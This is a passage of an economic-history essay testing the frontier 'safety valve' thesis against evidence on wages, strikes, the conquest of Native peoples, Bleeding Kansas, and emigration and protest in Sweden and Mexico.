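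Much of the advantage came from cheap food. In 1850, board cost about 26 percent less in the Midwest than in the Northeast. That difference was bigger than the whole advantage in common labourers' real wages, so Midwestern labourers probably earned less in dollars. The result therefore depends heavily on how one measures prices. In the 1998 version, which used slightly different price adjustments, the labourers' advantage in the 1820s was 27 percent instead of 32, and the advantage in the South disappeared.

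These figures support the condition that Murphy and Zellner's argument needs. Northern labour markets were connected to one another, and local ones were even better connected. A county whose wages were 10 percent above its state's average in 1850 typically had wage growth about 8 percent below average over the next ten years. Some of that slower growth may only reflect errors in the 1850 figures, because a county whose wages were overstated that year would seem to fall back at the next census.

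Evidence that eastern workers gained is much weaker, because the wage gap could also have closed through falling wages in the West. The closest test is whether the Northeast's relative wages rose as its share of the country's workers fell. For artisans they did, by nearly 0.8 percent for each 1 percent fall in share, which is close to the rate in the invented town. For common labourers, the people the safety valve was meant to help, the figure was only 0.2 percent and could easily be due to chance. For clerks it was practically zero. Industry was also growing in the Northeast in these years, which would have raised wages whether or not anyone left.

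The idea that departures were enough to raise wages fits the South worst. Between 1820 and 1860 the South Atlantic states' share of the national labour force fell from 38 to 20 percent. But their common labourers, who had earned slightly more than those in the Northeast in the 1820s, fell behind in the 1830s and further behind in the 1840s before recovering a little. The wage gap between the old South and the new South did not close either.

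Margo's explanation is that employers' demand for labour moved away from the South Atlantic states faster than the workers did. Cotton and cheap federal land drew demand west, and early factories drew it to the Northeast. Wages in the South Atlantic states might have been lower still if nobody had left, so the pattern does not refute the indirect valve, but it shows that wages can slip even in a region that loses a large share of its workers. Many of the southern migrants were enslaved people whom slave owners forced to move west with them, so their migration was certainly not an outlet for discontent.

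Margo also estimated how much westward movement raised average wages across the country. The effect was largest for clerks, whose average real wage after forty years was about 4.5 percent higher than it would have been if each region had kept its original share of workers. For common labourers, it was about 3 percent higher.

This calculation keeps each region's wages as they actually were and changes only how many people lived there, so it captures the gain to people who moved somewhere better paid. It leaves out the indirect safety valve, meaning any rise in eastern wages caused by their absence. If the migrants had stayed in the East, wages there would presumably have been lower than the ones Margo used, by an amount nobody has measured.

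Open land did not guarantee labourers steady progress. Their average real wages nationwide were about 10 percent lower in the 1850s than in the 1840s, though there was still plenty of land to settle. Most of the Midwest's wage advantage was gone well before the frontier supposedly closed. Margo cites estimates by the economic historian Joshua Rosenbloom that the advantage in 1890 was 10 percent for common labourers and 22 percent for artisans. If the frontier was still holding up eastern wages by then, its disappearance removed a much smaller attraction than had existed in the 1820s.

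### From wages to unions and strikes

Murphy and Zellner looked at wages partly to explain why American unions had stayed so small. They used "sequential growth" to mean that the advancing frontier kept adding "slabs" of resources to the economy. These slabs had many uses, so cities and factories followed the farms. They contrasted this with Russia, whose frontier had mostly added land with fewer uses. They argued that growth in each new region also created business for the older ones. This shortened slumps and gave workers more ways to get ahead, so they had less reason to organise.

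This depends on Murphy and Zellner's assumption that workers join unions less because of low pay than because of a gap between what they earn and what they hope to earn. A man who earns $1 a day and hopes for $1.10 may be content, while one who earns $1.50 but expected $2.50 is looking for a union.

The assumption can also work against Murphy and Zellner's argument, because a frontier raises hopes as well as wages. They quote the economist Benjamin Higgins, who thought the constant opening of new areas had helped keep the "log cabin to riches" folklore alive. If hopes rose faster than pay, open land would have made workers more dissatisfied. Nobody recorded the hopes of labourers in 1850, so this is hard to check.

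Murphy and Zellner's evidence that labour relations had been peaceful is thin. National strike figures begin only in 1880. They pointed to a strike of 100,000 workers in 1872 and argued that because it was exceptionally large for the time, the period must have been fairly quiet. They also cited estimates that well under 1 percent of workers belonged to unions in the 1880s. But by their own account, Turner thought the frontier process had largely stopped working by the 1880s. The figures therefore start at about the time the process is supposed to have failed, and there is no earlier series to compare them with.

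August Bolino, an economist at Saint Louis University, disputed the argument almost at once. In *Sequential Growth and the Development of American Unionism* (1960), he rejected both the claim that frontier growth had softened slumps for labour and the claim that it was largely responsible for keeping unions small. The timing also counts against the second claim. Richard Freeman's *Spurts in Union Growth* studies the great jump in American union membership during the Depression of the 1930s, some forty years after the census announcement. Membership also jumped in other countries, especially in the Depression, and most of them had no frontier to lose. Murphy and Zellner's idea about hopes fits the Depression quite well, since the collapse left people earning far less than they expected, but that explanation doesn't depend on the frontier.

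Some of the variation in unions and strikes within the United States has a more ordinary explanation than open land. *Collective Action and the Origins of the American Labor Movement* uses records of both by county and industry from around 1900, and finds that they were more likely where groups of workers were medium-sized and there were many employers. If that pattern holds generally, the way industry was organised could have kept unions weak in some places whatever was happening to western land.

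Conflict can be common where unions are few, and higher wages do not necessarily reduce it. Friedman, in a history of American unions for the Economic History Association's website, points out that wage earners who are treated badly can quit for a better job or join with others to demand change. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice. The safety-valve thesis assumes that people who can use exit will use voice less. But a good alternative also makes voice less dangerous, because workers who can find another job have less to fear from being sacked for striking. In Sweden, the chance to emigrate seems to have encouraged strikes.

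Better pay helps strikers more directly. A labourer who earns $6 a week and spends all of it cannot miss a payday. If his wage rises to $7 and he saves the extra dollar, after a year he has $52, enough to live on for more than eight weeks without work. His employer will also have trouble finding replacements if labour is scarce. An employer who understands this may raise wages before anyone walks out. If he misjudges it, he may face a longer strike than poorer workers could have sustained.

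## The record of conflict in the United States before and after 1890

If open land kept conflict low, Americans should have fought each other less while land was plentiful and more once it was gone. But two of the largest strike waves of the nineteenth century came in 1877 and 1886, before the 1890 census reported that the frontier had closed, when settlers were still moving into Kansas and Dakota in large numbers.

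### Strikes by date

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1938) published a history of American strikes that goes back to 1776, when printers in New York City stopped work until their employers raised their pay. Its early records are too haphazard to give reliable strike rates, but they show when people at the time thought strikes had become common. Philadelphia newspapers and trade papers mentioned 152 strikes between 1834 and 1836, which alarmed employers. In 1836 the federal government also sold about 20 million acres of public land, a record at the time. Strikes and land sales probably rose together because credit was easy and prices were climbing, so speculators bought land and workers demanded raises to keep up. Strikes became rare after the depression of 1837, although no more land was available than before.

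The Bureau's history includes one small example of the direct valve. In 1859, 1,700 shoe workers in Philadelphia struck for uniform pay. About 1,000 of them found work at the rates they wanted, and many of the others moved west. Those who moved were discontented wage earners leaving a city, as the thesis requires. Because they left after the strike, the West did not prevent it, though their departure may have made another one less likely.

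In 1877 railway workers at Martinsburg, West Virginia, struck after repeated wage cuts. The strike spread to most lines between St. Louis and the Atlantic, and the federal government sent troops against strikers in peacetime for the first time. In 1886 about 610,000 workers went on strike, more than three times the yearly average for the previous five years, and many wanted an eight-hour day. After a bomb killed several policemen at a strikers' meeting in Chicago's Haymarket Square that year, Illinois hanged four labour leaders.

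The dates of both waves count against the simple idea that open land kept strikes small and rare. A defender of the thesis could still argue that the waves would have been worse without the West, and the dates alone can't rule that out.

The table averages the Bureau's yearly totals, which begin in 1881, and compares them with economic historian Stanley Lebergott's estimates of how many people worked outside farming.

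| Period | Strikes per year | Strikers per year | Strikers as a share of non-farm workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1881–1890 | 967 | 273,000 | 2.5% |
| 1891–1900 | 1,413 | 388,000 | 2.5% |
| 1901–1905 | 2,901 | 584,000 | 2.9% |
| 1916–1920 | 3,727 | 1,938,000 | 6.5% |
| 1921–1930 | 1,150 | 600,000 | 1.7% |
| 1931–1936 | 1,565 | 868,000 | 2.1% |

The share of workers on strike stayed about the same between the 1880s and the 1890s, rather than rising as the thesis would predict. The number of strikers rose by over 40 percent, but the non-farm workforce grew about as fast. The larger increase came within the 1880s, from about 177,000 strikers a year in the first half of the decade to 369,000 in the second.

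The strike rate was lower in the 1920s than in the 1880s, which should not have happened if losing the frontier had permanently raised conflict. The Bureau found that strikes generally rose when business was good and fell when jobs disappeared, though 1894 was a large exception. The figures have gaps, including all of 1906 to 1913, but those gaps can't explain the low rate in the 1920s.

### Homesteads and hired hands

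The frontier remained open to homesteaders after 1890. Walter Nugent (2019), in *Does Turner Still Live?*, points out that settlers patented more homesteads between 1900 and 1920 than in the previous forty years. A patent gave settlers final title to the land after several years of residence. Some who took title in 1900 had therefore arrived in the mid-1890s, but most of these homesteads clearly date from after Turner gave his paper.

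The later homesteads were often on poorer land. In 1909 Congress doubled the standard plot on many dry lands to 320 acres because 160 acres there could not support a family. For a labourer hoping to start a farm, the frontier may have begun to close well before 1890, as the good land near railways filled up, and may have finished closing long after.

This makes the strike record harder to use as a test, because the result depends on which closing date a historian chooses. The strike rate hardly changed in the decade after 1890, but strikes fell sharply after around 1920. Another possible date is 1934, when the Taylor Grazing Act largely ended homesteading. Strikes were rising then, but the jump had come in 1933, when the number of strikers more than tripled.

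Hired labour was also common in much of the West. In a 1987 essay, the historian Carlos Schwantes described a "wageworkers' frontier" of mines, railways, logging camps and harvests, where men moved from job to job and few had much chance of working for themselves. Going west could mean exchanging one employer for another. Even owning land did not always free people from wages. During the depression of the 1890s, a Californian named Matthews, who had owned a small farm for years, travelled in search of paid work while his wife Rebecca looked after the mortgaged farm.

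Western strikes could be very violent. The Western Federation of Miners fought mine owners in 1903 and 1904 at Cripple Creek, Colorado, where there had been a bitter strike ten years earlier. In 1914 militia set fire to a tent colony of striking coal miners at Ludlow, Colorado. The 1886 strike wave was also partly western, since its big railway strikes mainly involved repair-shop workers in the Southwest.

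Schwantes had earlier studied the Pacific Northwest in 1885 and 1886, when railway building slowed and left many men without work. He argued that workers' anger came partly from hopes the frontier had raised, because they had come expecting a promised land and felt cheated out of their inheritance. Some drove Chinese workers out of Tacoma and Seattle. In the same period, white miners at Rock Springs, Wyoming, killed at least 28 Chinese miners.

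The West had too many hard strikes to be a good example of a place where discontented workers could escape conflict with employers. This does not prove that western workers were more militant than eastern ones. Labour historians still disagree about how distinctive the West was, and James Gregory notes that the arguments that it was exceptional have become more complicated.

### The people already on the land

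Strike records leave out the conflict that made land available to settlers. In 1894 the Census Office estimated that the United States had fought more than 40 wars against Native nations, and that these wars had killed about 19,000 white people and 30,000 Native people. It thought the true number of Native deaths was probably much higher, perhaps by half. The estimate came from the government that had won the wars, and it included only deaths in fighting.

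Historians have studied California most closely. Sherburne Cook estimated that settlers and soldiers killed about 4,500 Native people there in the two decades after the gold rush began. Benjamin Madley's *An American Genocide* (2016) documents many more killings and estimates 9,492 to 16,094 deaths from 1846 to 1873. The difference depends partly on how much a historian trusts scattered newspaper reports and letters, which often give only a rough number of dead.

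California's Native population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000 over the same period. Disease, hunger and displacement killed most of the others. Not every death from disease was a killing, but some of these deaths, including some from disease, followed from settlers taking the places where people had hunted and gathered food.

These numbers are large compared with the deaths from the industrial conflict that the frontier supposedly relieved. In a 1969 survey of American labour violence for a federal commission, Philip Taft and Philip Ross documented about 700 deaths in almost a century of disputes. Their count is surely incomplete, but even Cook's lower estimate for California alone is more than six times as large.

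The safety valve might still have prevented deaths in eastern cities, which we can't count because they never happened. But to reduce violence overall, it would have had to prevent more deaths than the killing in the West caused. Nobody has shown anything close to that. The evidence fits much better with the narrower claim that expansion may have reduced conflict among settlers while increasing conflict between settlers and Native people.

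### Who would govern Kansas?

Open land also divided the settlers. Under the Missouri Compromise of 1820, Congress had banned slavery in most of the northern part of the Louisiana Purchase, which the United States bought from France in 1803. The Kansas–Nebraska Act of 1854 repealed that ban and let the settlers of each new territory decide whether to allow slavery, so either side could win Kansas by moving more voters there.

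Supporters and opponents of slavery both sent settlers to Kansas. An official count in early 1855 found 2,905 eligible voters in the territory, but more than 6,000 people voted in the March election because armed men had crossed over from Missouri for the day. The pro-slavery winners passed laws protecting slavery, their opponents set up a rival government, and by the following year the two sides were killing each other. In May 1856 a pro-slavery force sacked the town of Lawrence, and a few days later the abolitionist John Brown and his followers murdered five settlers.

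The conflict known as "Bleeding Kansas" killed fewer people than its name suggests. In a 1995 study, the historian Dale Watts found records of 157 violent deaths in the territory between 1854 and 1861, and could connect 56 of them to politics or slavery. The dispute did much more damage politically, helping to destroy the Whig Party and create the Republican Party, which wanted to keep slavery out of the territories. After Abraham Lincoln won the presidency on that platform in 1860, seven southern states left the Union before he took office. The war that followed killed between 620,000 and 750,000 soldiers, by the usual estimates.

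Slavery caused the Civil War, and Americans would have quarrelled over it even without western land. They disagreed about enslaved people who escaped north, for example. But Congress had to choose a rule on slavery for each new territory, and each new state would add two senators. A slave owner in Georgia with no plans to move to Kansas could still fear that a free Kansas would one day help outlaw slavery in Georgia.

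The safety-valve thesis assumes that people who want different things can avoid each other if there is enough room. In Kansas, open land caused conflict because whoever settled it would gain power over the people who had stayed behind. This danger is separate from running out of land and arises while land is still open.

### Did expansion move the conflict elsewhere?

Patricia Limerick's *The Legacy of Conquest* (1987) became the founding text of what its supporters called the New Western History. Limerick asked historians to treat the West as a place that several peoples had competed for and still lived in, rather than as a moving frontier line. On this view, the conflicts over land, water and legal rights continued after 1890. Limerick also mocked the search for a date when the frontier closed. Nugent quotes her preferred candidate, the moment when tourists began paying to see Native war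 dances and visit Chinatown.

Greg Grandin, another historian, argues more broadly in *The End of the Myth* (2019) that expansion let the United States avoid dealing with inequality and racism at home, because it could always direct the anger outwards. High Country News cites two of his examples. President Andrew Jackson, who took office in 1829, tried to calm class resentment by violently opening new land to settlers. The war with Spain in 1898 helped reconcile white northerners and southerners, who had fought each other in the 1860s, around a shared nationalism.

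Grandin is a severe critic of Turner, but his argument depends on much of the safety-valve thesis being true. *Continental Drift*, The American Scholar's review of Grandin's book, observes that both men thought the moving frontier was central to American politics. Turner thought it spread equality, while Grandin calls it a way of "fleeing forward" from problems the country should have faced. Expansion could not have offered that escape unless it relieved some conflict at home.

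A defender of Turner could fairly reply that his thesis is about peace among people inside the expanding society, so cruelty to outsiders does not refute it. The defender could add that the United States had no revolution in 1848, when much of Europe did, and never developed a large socialist party. A few historians still defend Turner. Paul Andrew Hutton, a historian of the West at the University of New Mexico, told Nugent that he still teaches Turner and firmly believes Turner was right.

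The reply works as a defence of Turner's logic but gives up most of the thesis's appeal. Advocates usually present a frontier as a way to make life more peaceful, and few would present it as a way to choose who suffers. The comparison with Europe is also weak evidence. By 1848 most white American men could vote, while most men in France and the German states could not, so Americans had less reason to revolt.

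The timing in Grandin's claim is also questionable. He argues that the valve has now failed for good, that President Donald Trump's border wall marks the end of belief in limitless expansion, and that extremism has turned inward as a result. A reviewer for the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2020) found some "kinks" in this argument, noting that Trump's slogan, "Make America Great Again", was partly a rejection of Barack Obama's more realistic view of the country's place in the world. This suggests that Trump's movement had not accepted limits.

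Grandin's account is hard to test if any war abroad shows the valve working and any unrest at home shows it failing. Strike counts offer a rough check on one part of it. The number of strikes rose from 1,098 in 1898 to 1,838 in 1899, just after the quick victory over Spain, and reached a record 4,450 in 1917, the year the United States entered the First World War. Foreign wars did not calm workers, though they may have eased the quarrel between North and South.

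In one early American case, blocking expansion seems to have increased conflict. After 1763 the British government tried to stop colonists from settling beyond the Appalachians. Publishers Weekly's *The End of the Myth*, another review of Grandin, lists this ban among the many grievances behind the American Revolution. But the obstacle was a distant government, which colonists could blame, rather than a shortage of land. Wealthy land speculators also resented the ban at least as much as poor farmers did.

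### Fear of a closed frontier

Many Americans thought the land was running out long before the census reported it. In *The Closing Gates of Democracy*, David Wrobel (1991) traces this worry to the 1870s. The reformer Henry George calculated in 1871 that about 450 million acres of public farmland remained, and predicted that within a generation people would be astonished at how recklessly the government had given it away. Thomas Donaldson, who compiled the official history of the public lands, claimed in 1884 that only five million acres of purely agricultural land were left. Later homesteads show that his estimate was far too low.

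The journalist Charles Nordhoff suggested in 1875 how open land might have kept people content even if almost none of them used it. He thought perhaps one poor labourer in a thousand took up public land, but that the others knew they could, so they felt they had chosen their position and were more willing to put up with it. If Nordhoff was right, the effect would not appear in the migration counts or the wage figures, and it would end when people stopped believing land was available, whether or not any remained.

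Americans' reaction to the fear that the frontier was closing gives some support to the idea that closure raises conflict. Writers who thought the country was full wanted to keep foreigners from buying land or immigrating. Congress restricted foreign landholding in 1887. The Dawes Act of the same year broke up reservations into individual plots and transferred millions of acres of Native land to white settlers. A few people turned their attention to Canada, including Erastus Wiman, a Canadian businessman who asked in 1890 whether it was time for the "Capture of Canada".

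Most of these demands failed for decades. Opponents of immigration limits kept winning until the 1920s, and most Americans took no interest in annexing Canada. Wrobel also thinks anxiety about the frontier was only one influence on attitudes to immigrants, alongside racism and alarm about the cities. Some campaigners may have added the frontier to a case they would have made anyway. Native people suffered the clearest harm, since they still held land that settlers wanted and had little power to keep it.

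### The Depression and abundance

Roosevelt and his advisers pointed to the closed frontier after the crash of 1929, and *The Frontier Thesis and the Great Depression* (Kesselman, 1968) shows that writers with almost nothing else in common did too. Marxists said that the frontier had delayed class struggle in America and that capitalism was now decaying there as it was elsewhere. Lawrence Dennis, an American fascist, argued that capitalism could survive only while the nation expanded. Walter Prescott Webb, a historian of the Great Plains, described the public lands as an old form of poor relief that the government was only replacing when it began paying relief in 1933.

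Herbert Hoover, who lost the presidency in the 1932 election, rejected the conclusion that growth was over. He thought there were still frontiers in science and invention, and that a nation would stop progressing if it believed progress was no longer possible. Hoover and supporters of Roosevelt's New Deal could agree that the land frontier had closed and still disagree about what the government should do.

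The closing of the frontier is hard to blame for the Depression, because income per person roughly doubled between 1890 and 1929, after the frontier had closed. The economist Alvin Hansen made the argument more carefully in 1938. He warned that the end of territorial expansion, together with slower population growth and too few new industries, would leave the economy short of profitable investments. But the long boom after the Second World War happened without any new land.

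David Potter wrote *People of Plenty* (1954) during that boom. He argued that industry had opened up resources as rich as the prairie, and he explained why abundance might reduce conflict. If a town has $1,000 to divide, its poorest residents can gain $100 only if somebody else loses it. If the town's income grows to $1,200, they can gain $100 and leave the other $100 of growth for everyone else. Potter thought American politicians had often promised to raise the poor without taking anything from the rich, and that abundance made this promise believable. Bunk's *The Myth of the American Frontier*, an essay on Grandin's book, argues instead that the wealth of a continent, and even of the planet, is finite and that past a certain point one person's gain is another's loss.

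Each could be right about a different period. Industry clearly made up for the missing land after 1890, and the essay is about a limit that technology had not reached. But growth did not make industrial America peaceful. Strikes were much more frequent in the prosperous years from 1901 to 1905 than in the depressed years before. Potter's argument explains why Americans rarely tried to overthrow the system better than it explains how often they went on strike.

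### Counties with a long frontier history

Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse (2020), in *Frontier Culture*, offer stronger statistical evidence about the frontier's lasting effects. They mapped the frontier line from 1790 to 1890 and counted how many years each county spent within about 100 kilometres of it while having fewer than six people per square mile. They compared counties within the same state so that differences between states would not explain the result.

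Frontier counties were more individualist at the time, as measured partly by how often parents gave children unusual names. Counties with a longer frontier history are still more opposed to redistribution today. This is the small effect that the Weinersmiths accepted. At about 1 percent per decade, three extra decades of frontier history would raise support for welfare cuts from 50 people in 100 to 51 or 52.

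Bazzi and colleagues find that individualists chose to move to the frontier and that living there made people more individualist. To separate the two effects, they used surges in immigration to the United States. A county on the frontier during a surge filled up quickly, so it spent fewer years on the frontier for reasons that had little to do with the county itself. The method is sensible, but a surge could have changed who settled in a county as well as how fast they came.

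Many historians criticized the paper on Twitter, as Broadstreet's *On the Frontier Thesis* recounts. Part of the dispute was over whether to revive Turner's ideas at all. The statistical result does not depend on his view of Native people or on the claim that the frontier made America democratic, but it is also not direct evidence about strikes, riots or wars.

This effect may matter more after a frontier closes. Once people can no longer leave a bad situation, a society can keep the peace by giving them more where they are, such as relief payments or public jobs. Bazzi and colleagues' findings suggest that long experience of open land makes voters slightly less willing to do that. If so, the frontier could have reduced conflict while it lasted but made such programs harder to establish afterward. The effect is much too small to make them impossible, and the New Deal won large majorities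 in many western states.

### Why the dates can't settle it

Turner read his paper in July 1893, during a financial panic. A year later, 690,000 workers went on strike, the highest yearly total yet, and federal troops arrived in Chicago during a strike against the Pullman railway-car company. The Wilson Quarterly (1990) notes that some of these soldiers had fought Native people on the frontier. Pullman had cut wages in a severe depression, which is enough to explain the strike without assuming that conflict moved east once the West was full.

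Each of the other candidate dates for the frontier's closing also coincides with changes that could have affected conflict on their own. Union membership grew from under half a million in 1897 to about two million in 1904, so strikes would probably have increased regardless of how much land was available. Immigration reached record levels in the same decade, then fell sharply after Congress restricted it in the 1920s. The First World War doubled the cost of living between 1914 and 1920 and gave workers a strong reason to demand raises. Factories also grew larger throughout the period, bringing together thousands of workers who had the same employer and complaints.

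These causes changed together, so a few decades of figures from one country cannot separate them. Better data on strikes before 1881 would help only a little, because they would not show how many strikes the United States would have had in 1877 with no West to go to, or in 1905 with another hundred million acres of good land. To estimate that, researchers need to compare places that went through the same depressions and wars but differed in how many of their people could leave.

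## Natural experiments in Sweden, Mexico and El Salvador: what emigration did to protest at home

Emigration from Sweden, Mexico and El Salvador allows comparisons between places that many people left and places that few did. Two Swedish parishes in 1900 had the same laws and went through the same slumps, but one might have sent a large share of its people to Minnesota and the other hardly anyone. If emigration reduces discontent at home, the first parish should have had less protest.

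A simple comparison would still mislead, because a harsh employer could cause both emigration and strikes. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which something outside people's control made leaving easier in some places or years than in others. They have used frosts to study Sweden, the 1929 stock-market crash to study Mexico, and a four-day war in Central America to study El Salvador. The results suggest that emigration increased protest at home in Sweden but reduced it in Mexico and El Salvador.

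Most of these emigrants left for jobs rather than for unclaimed land. The Homestead Act attracted some Swedes in the 1860s, but later Swedish emigration rose and fell with the gap between American and Swedish incomes. Mexicans mostly went north to work for wages.

### Exit and voice

Hirschman introduced the terms "exit" and "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), after puzzling over why the Nigerian state railway stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain. He thought countries could work the same way, because if dissidents leave, fewer people remain to push for reform.

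Hirschman later argued, in 1978, that exit could also strengthen voice, because many European countries had become democracies after a period of mass emigration (Karadja and Prawitz, *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, 2018). The paper also quotes the French statesman Turgot, who thought in the eighteenth century that the asylum America offered "will oblige the European governments to be just and enlightened".

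Emigration can discourage protest even among people who stay. In a made-up example, a village needs 60 of its 100 families to sign a petition for land, and 70 are willing. If 15 of the willing families leave for Texas, only 55 remain. They know the petition would fail and that landowners may attack anyone who signs, so none of them sign.

Being able to emigrate can also make protest safer. For example, a Swedish worker might earn 600 kronor a year. A union could raise this to 650, but there is a one in five chance that his employer will sack and blacklist him for joining, which would leave him earning 200. Joining is worth 560 on average, so he stays out. If a cousin in Minnesota can find him work worth 550 after the cost of moving, joining is worth 630, so he joins.

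If the work in Minnesota were worth 700, he would leave at once and the union would lose him. So the option to emigrate can turn a worker into an activist or an emigrant, depending on how leaving compares with staying.

### Swedish frosts and the labour movement

About 1.3 million people left Sweden between 1860 and 1920, equal to a quarter of its average population in those years. The first large wave followed crop failures in the 1860s. May 1867 was the coldest May in Swedish records, and some places still had frost in June. Nearly 1 percent of the population left in 1869 alone.

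Early emigrants made it easier for others to follow. They wrote home about jobs and paid for relatives' tickets. Up to half of all travellers used a ticket bought by someone in America. A parish that lost many people in the late 1860s therefore tended to keep losing them for decades, and chance weather could still affect how many residents had American relatives forty years later.

Karadja and Prawitz estimated how emigration affected local politics in about 2,400 Swedish municipalities. For each one, they counted the growing-season months between 1864 and 1867 that had unusually many frosty nights. They combined this count with the municipality's nearness to Gothenburg or Malmö, the ports that handled over 95 percent of emigrants. A bad harvest should push more people abroad if they live near one of these ports, because they have less far to travel. Neither measure would be enough alone,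 since a ruined harvest could also change a place's politics by making it poor, and ports also bring trade.

Suppose frost raises emigration from 100 to 130 per thousand residents near a port, but only from 80 to 90 far from one. Frost alone accounts for 10 of the 30 extra emigrants near the port, and the combination of frost and a nearby port accounts for the other 20. If frost also raises union membership by 6 per thousand near the port and by 2 far away, the combination accounts for 4 extra members. Dividing 4 by 20 gives one extra union member for every five extra emigrants. The real calculation follows the same logic, with logarithms and many controls.

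This method works only if frost did not affect places near the emigration ports differently for some other reason. For example, farmers there might have found it easier to buy grain from elsewhere. To allow for this, Karadja and Prawitz also combined frost with the distance to the nearest town and to the nearest of Sweden's ten biggest trading ports, and the results barely changed. Frosts outside the growing season, which don't ruin crops, had no clear effect on emigration or politics.

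| Outcome | Estimated effect of 10 percent more emigration |
|---|---|
| Share of residents in unions or the Social Democratic Party, 1900–1920 | +0.2 percentage points |
| Share of residents in the 1909 general strike | +0.3 points |
| Vote for left-wing parties, 1911–1921 | +1.2 points |
| Turnout, 1911–1921 | +0.8 points |
| Local welfare spending per person, 1919 | +4% |

Karadja and Prawitz say that doubling emigration raised labour movement membership by 2.3 percentage points, enough to lift an average municipality to the edge of the top tenth. They seem to have converted from logarithms using an approximation that is accurate only for small changes, and the exact figure is probably nearer 1.6 points. Either figure is large relative to the Swedish labour movement, which had only 75,724 members in 1900, under 2 percent of the population.

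In 1909, Swedish employers who wanted to cut wages locked out thousands of workers, and the unions answered with a general strike of about 300,000 people that lasted three months. The unions were widely thought to have lost, and a socialist newspaper then told workers to emigrate.

In 1918 the richest residents could still cast up to 40 times as many votes as others in Swedish local elections, so local elites had little reason to fear the voters. Welfare spending was nevertheless higher that year where more people had emigrated, which suggests that these elites were making concessions.

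### Why emigration might have strengthened Swedish unions

Karadja and Prawitz think the main reason may be that workers had somewhere to go if an employer punished them. Employers could sack, evict and blacklist union members. Unions in Stockholm ran English classes and helped members emigrate, and the Social Democrats' main newspaper reported on jobs in America.

The company town of Ljusne fits this explanation, but also Hirschman's first theory. The main employer owned every building there and banned political and union activity. After a clash with the local Social Democrats in 1906, the company fired their leaders and threatened others with eviction, and more than a hundred workers emigrated. One fired organiser said there were "only two places in the world for us, Ljusne or America". Being able to leave for America probably made the workers bolder, but their departure rid the employer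 of more than a hundred opponents. He also lost his good reputation, because the national press reported the exodus.

These places soon made up most of the population they lost to emigration. For every ten residents who emigrated, about eight were replaced, mainly because fewer people moved elsewhere in Sweden and partly through extra births. Yet farm labourers' wages rose faster between 1860 and 1910 in counties with more emigration. This fits the part of the indirect valve that works through the threat of leaving, which can raise pay even if the workforce does not shrink. But the wage evidence is weak, because there were only 23 counties and industry was also growing where emigration was high.

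Another possibility is that conservatives were more likely to leave, which would have made the remaining population more left-wing without changing anyone's mind. Karadja and Prawitz tested an extreme version of this by assuming that none of the emigrants would ever have joined the labour movement or voted for the left. The effect on the left-wing vote fell by about half, and the effect on membership also shrank, but neither disappeared.

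American ideas also do not seem to explain the result, because emigration did not increase membership in free churches or temperance lodges, both of which had strong American links.

Swedish landowners and politicians took emigration seriously. Some wanted to restrict it, but in 1913 the public commission on emigration recommended political reforms that would give ordinary people a reason to stay. Landowners wanted people to stay as labourers. In a 1904 parliamentary debate, the agriculture minister discussed whether the state should help poor farmers buy plots large enough to live on, or plots so small that the owners would still have to work for someone else.

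### The dispute over the Swedish results

Per Pettersson-Lidbom, an economist at Stockholm University, reanalysed the data and concluded that emigration had no relationship to political outcomes. In the first version of his comment (Pettersson-Lidbom 2020), he argued that about 30 percent of Swedish emigrants were missing from the records. This would matter most if the missing emigrants came disproportionately from certain kinds of places. For example, if villagers first moved to Gothenburg and sailed a year later, the records might count them as emigrants from the city.

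He also objected that Karadja and Prawitz had weather data from only 32 stations in 1864–67 for their 2,400 municipalities, so dozens of municipalities shared the same frost record. If the area around one station differed from other areas for some unrelated reason, they could mistake that difference for an effect of frost and emigration.

*A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"* (Karadja and Prawitz, 2020) reported two tests that found no bias from missing emigrants. Karadja and Prawitz said that controlling separately for each weather station removes most of the variation their method depends on, so they would expect a weak result even if the effect is real. Their results held up when they controlled for frost more flexibly and when they changed or dropped the regional controls.

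Pettersson-Lidbom was not persuaded, and his revised comment, also called *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022), added that the original analysis had not controlled for migration within Sweden and had problems with its statistical inference. The version published later that year concludes that the results fail with better controls, valid inference or a better measure of emigration, according to Stockholm University's summary, *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022). The inference problem matters because the 2,400 municipalities share 32 frost records, so they provide far less independent evidence than 2,400 separate experiments would. Karadja and Prawitz had already allowed for shared weather stations in their original paper, so the disagreement is about whether they did so correctly.

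The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote about the exchange in *This one pushes all my buttons* (2021). He listed weather-based methods and measurement error among his concerns, but he had not looked into the details.

The objection about weather stations is the hardest to dismiss. Karadja and Prawitz are right that the stricter test has little statistical power, but that also means the data may be too limited to show an effect of this size reliably. The link between emigration and protest in Sweden is plausible and has good supporting stories, but the percentages in the table deserve much less confidence.

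### Mexico before and after 1929

The Mexican Revolution of the 1910s led to a huge land reform, but villages usually had to petition for land. Petitioners faced violence from landowners and sanctions from officials while they waited for a decision, according to *Seminar Summary* (Frim-Abrams, 2024), a report on a talk by the Yale political scientist Emily Sellars.

A family that could go to the United States had less reason to take that risk. In a summary of her research, Sellars (2016) reports that land reform lagged in areas of high emigration until 1929. The crash that year destroyed American jobs and closed off emigration, and many Mexicans went home, some of them under pressure from American authorities. After 1930, reform moved faster in the areas that had sent the most emigrants.

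Sellars used fixed effects to compare how land reform changed over time in high- and low-emigration areas. This method removes the effects of permanent differences between places, such as soil or distance from the border, and of changes that affected the whole country equally. Suppose a high-emigration district went from 2 land grants a year in the 1920s to 10 in the 1930s, while a low-emigration district went from 4 to 8. National politics could explain why both numbers rose, but something else must explain why the first district overtook the second.

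That helps address one rival explanation, the arrival of President Lázaro Cárdenas in 1934. Spectre's *Mexico's Ejido Experiment* notes that large expropriations took off only under Cárdenas, who was unusually committed to peasants. His arrival can account for the national surge, but it can explain the reversal only if he favoured districts that had sent many people north.

A bigger problem is that the Cristero War, a Catholic uprising against the government, also ended in 1929. It was strongest in the centre-west, a major source of emigrants, where many Catholics opposed land reform. Peace could have allowed reform to catch up there even if the border had stayed open. High-emigration areas also lost the money relatives had been sending home, so people may have demanded land because they had become poorer.

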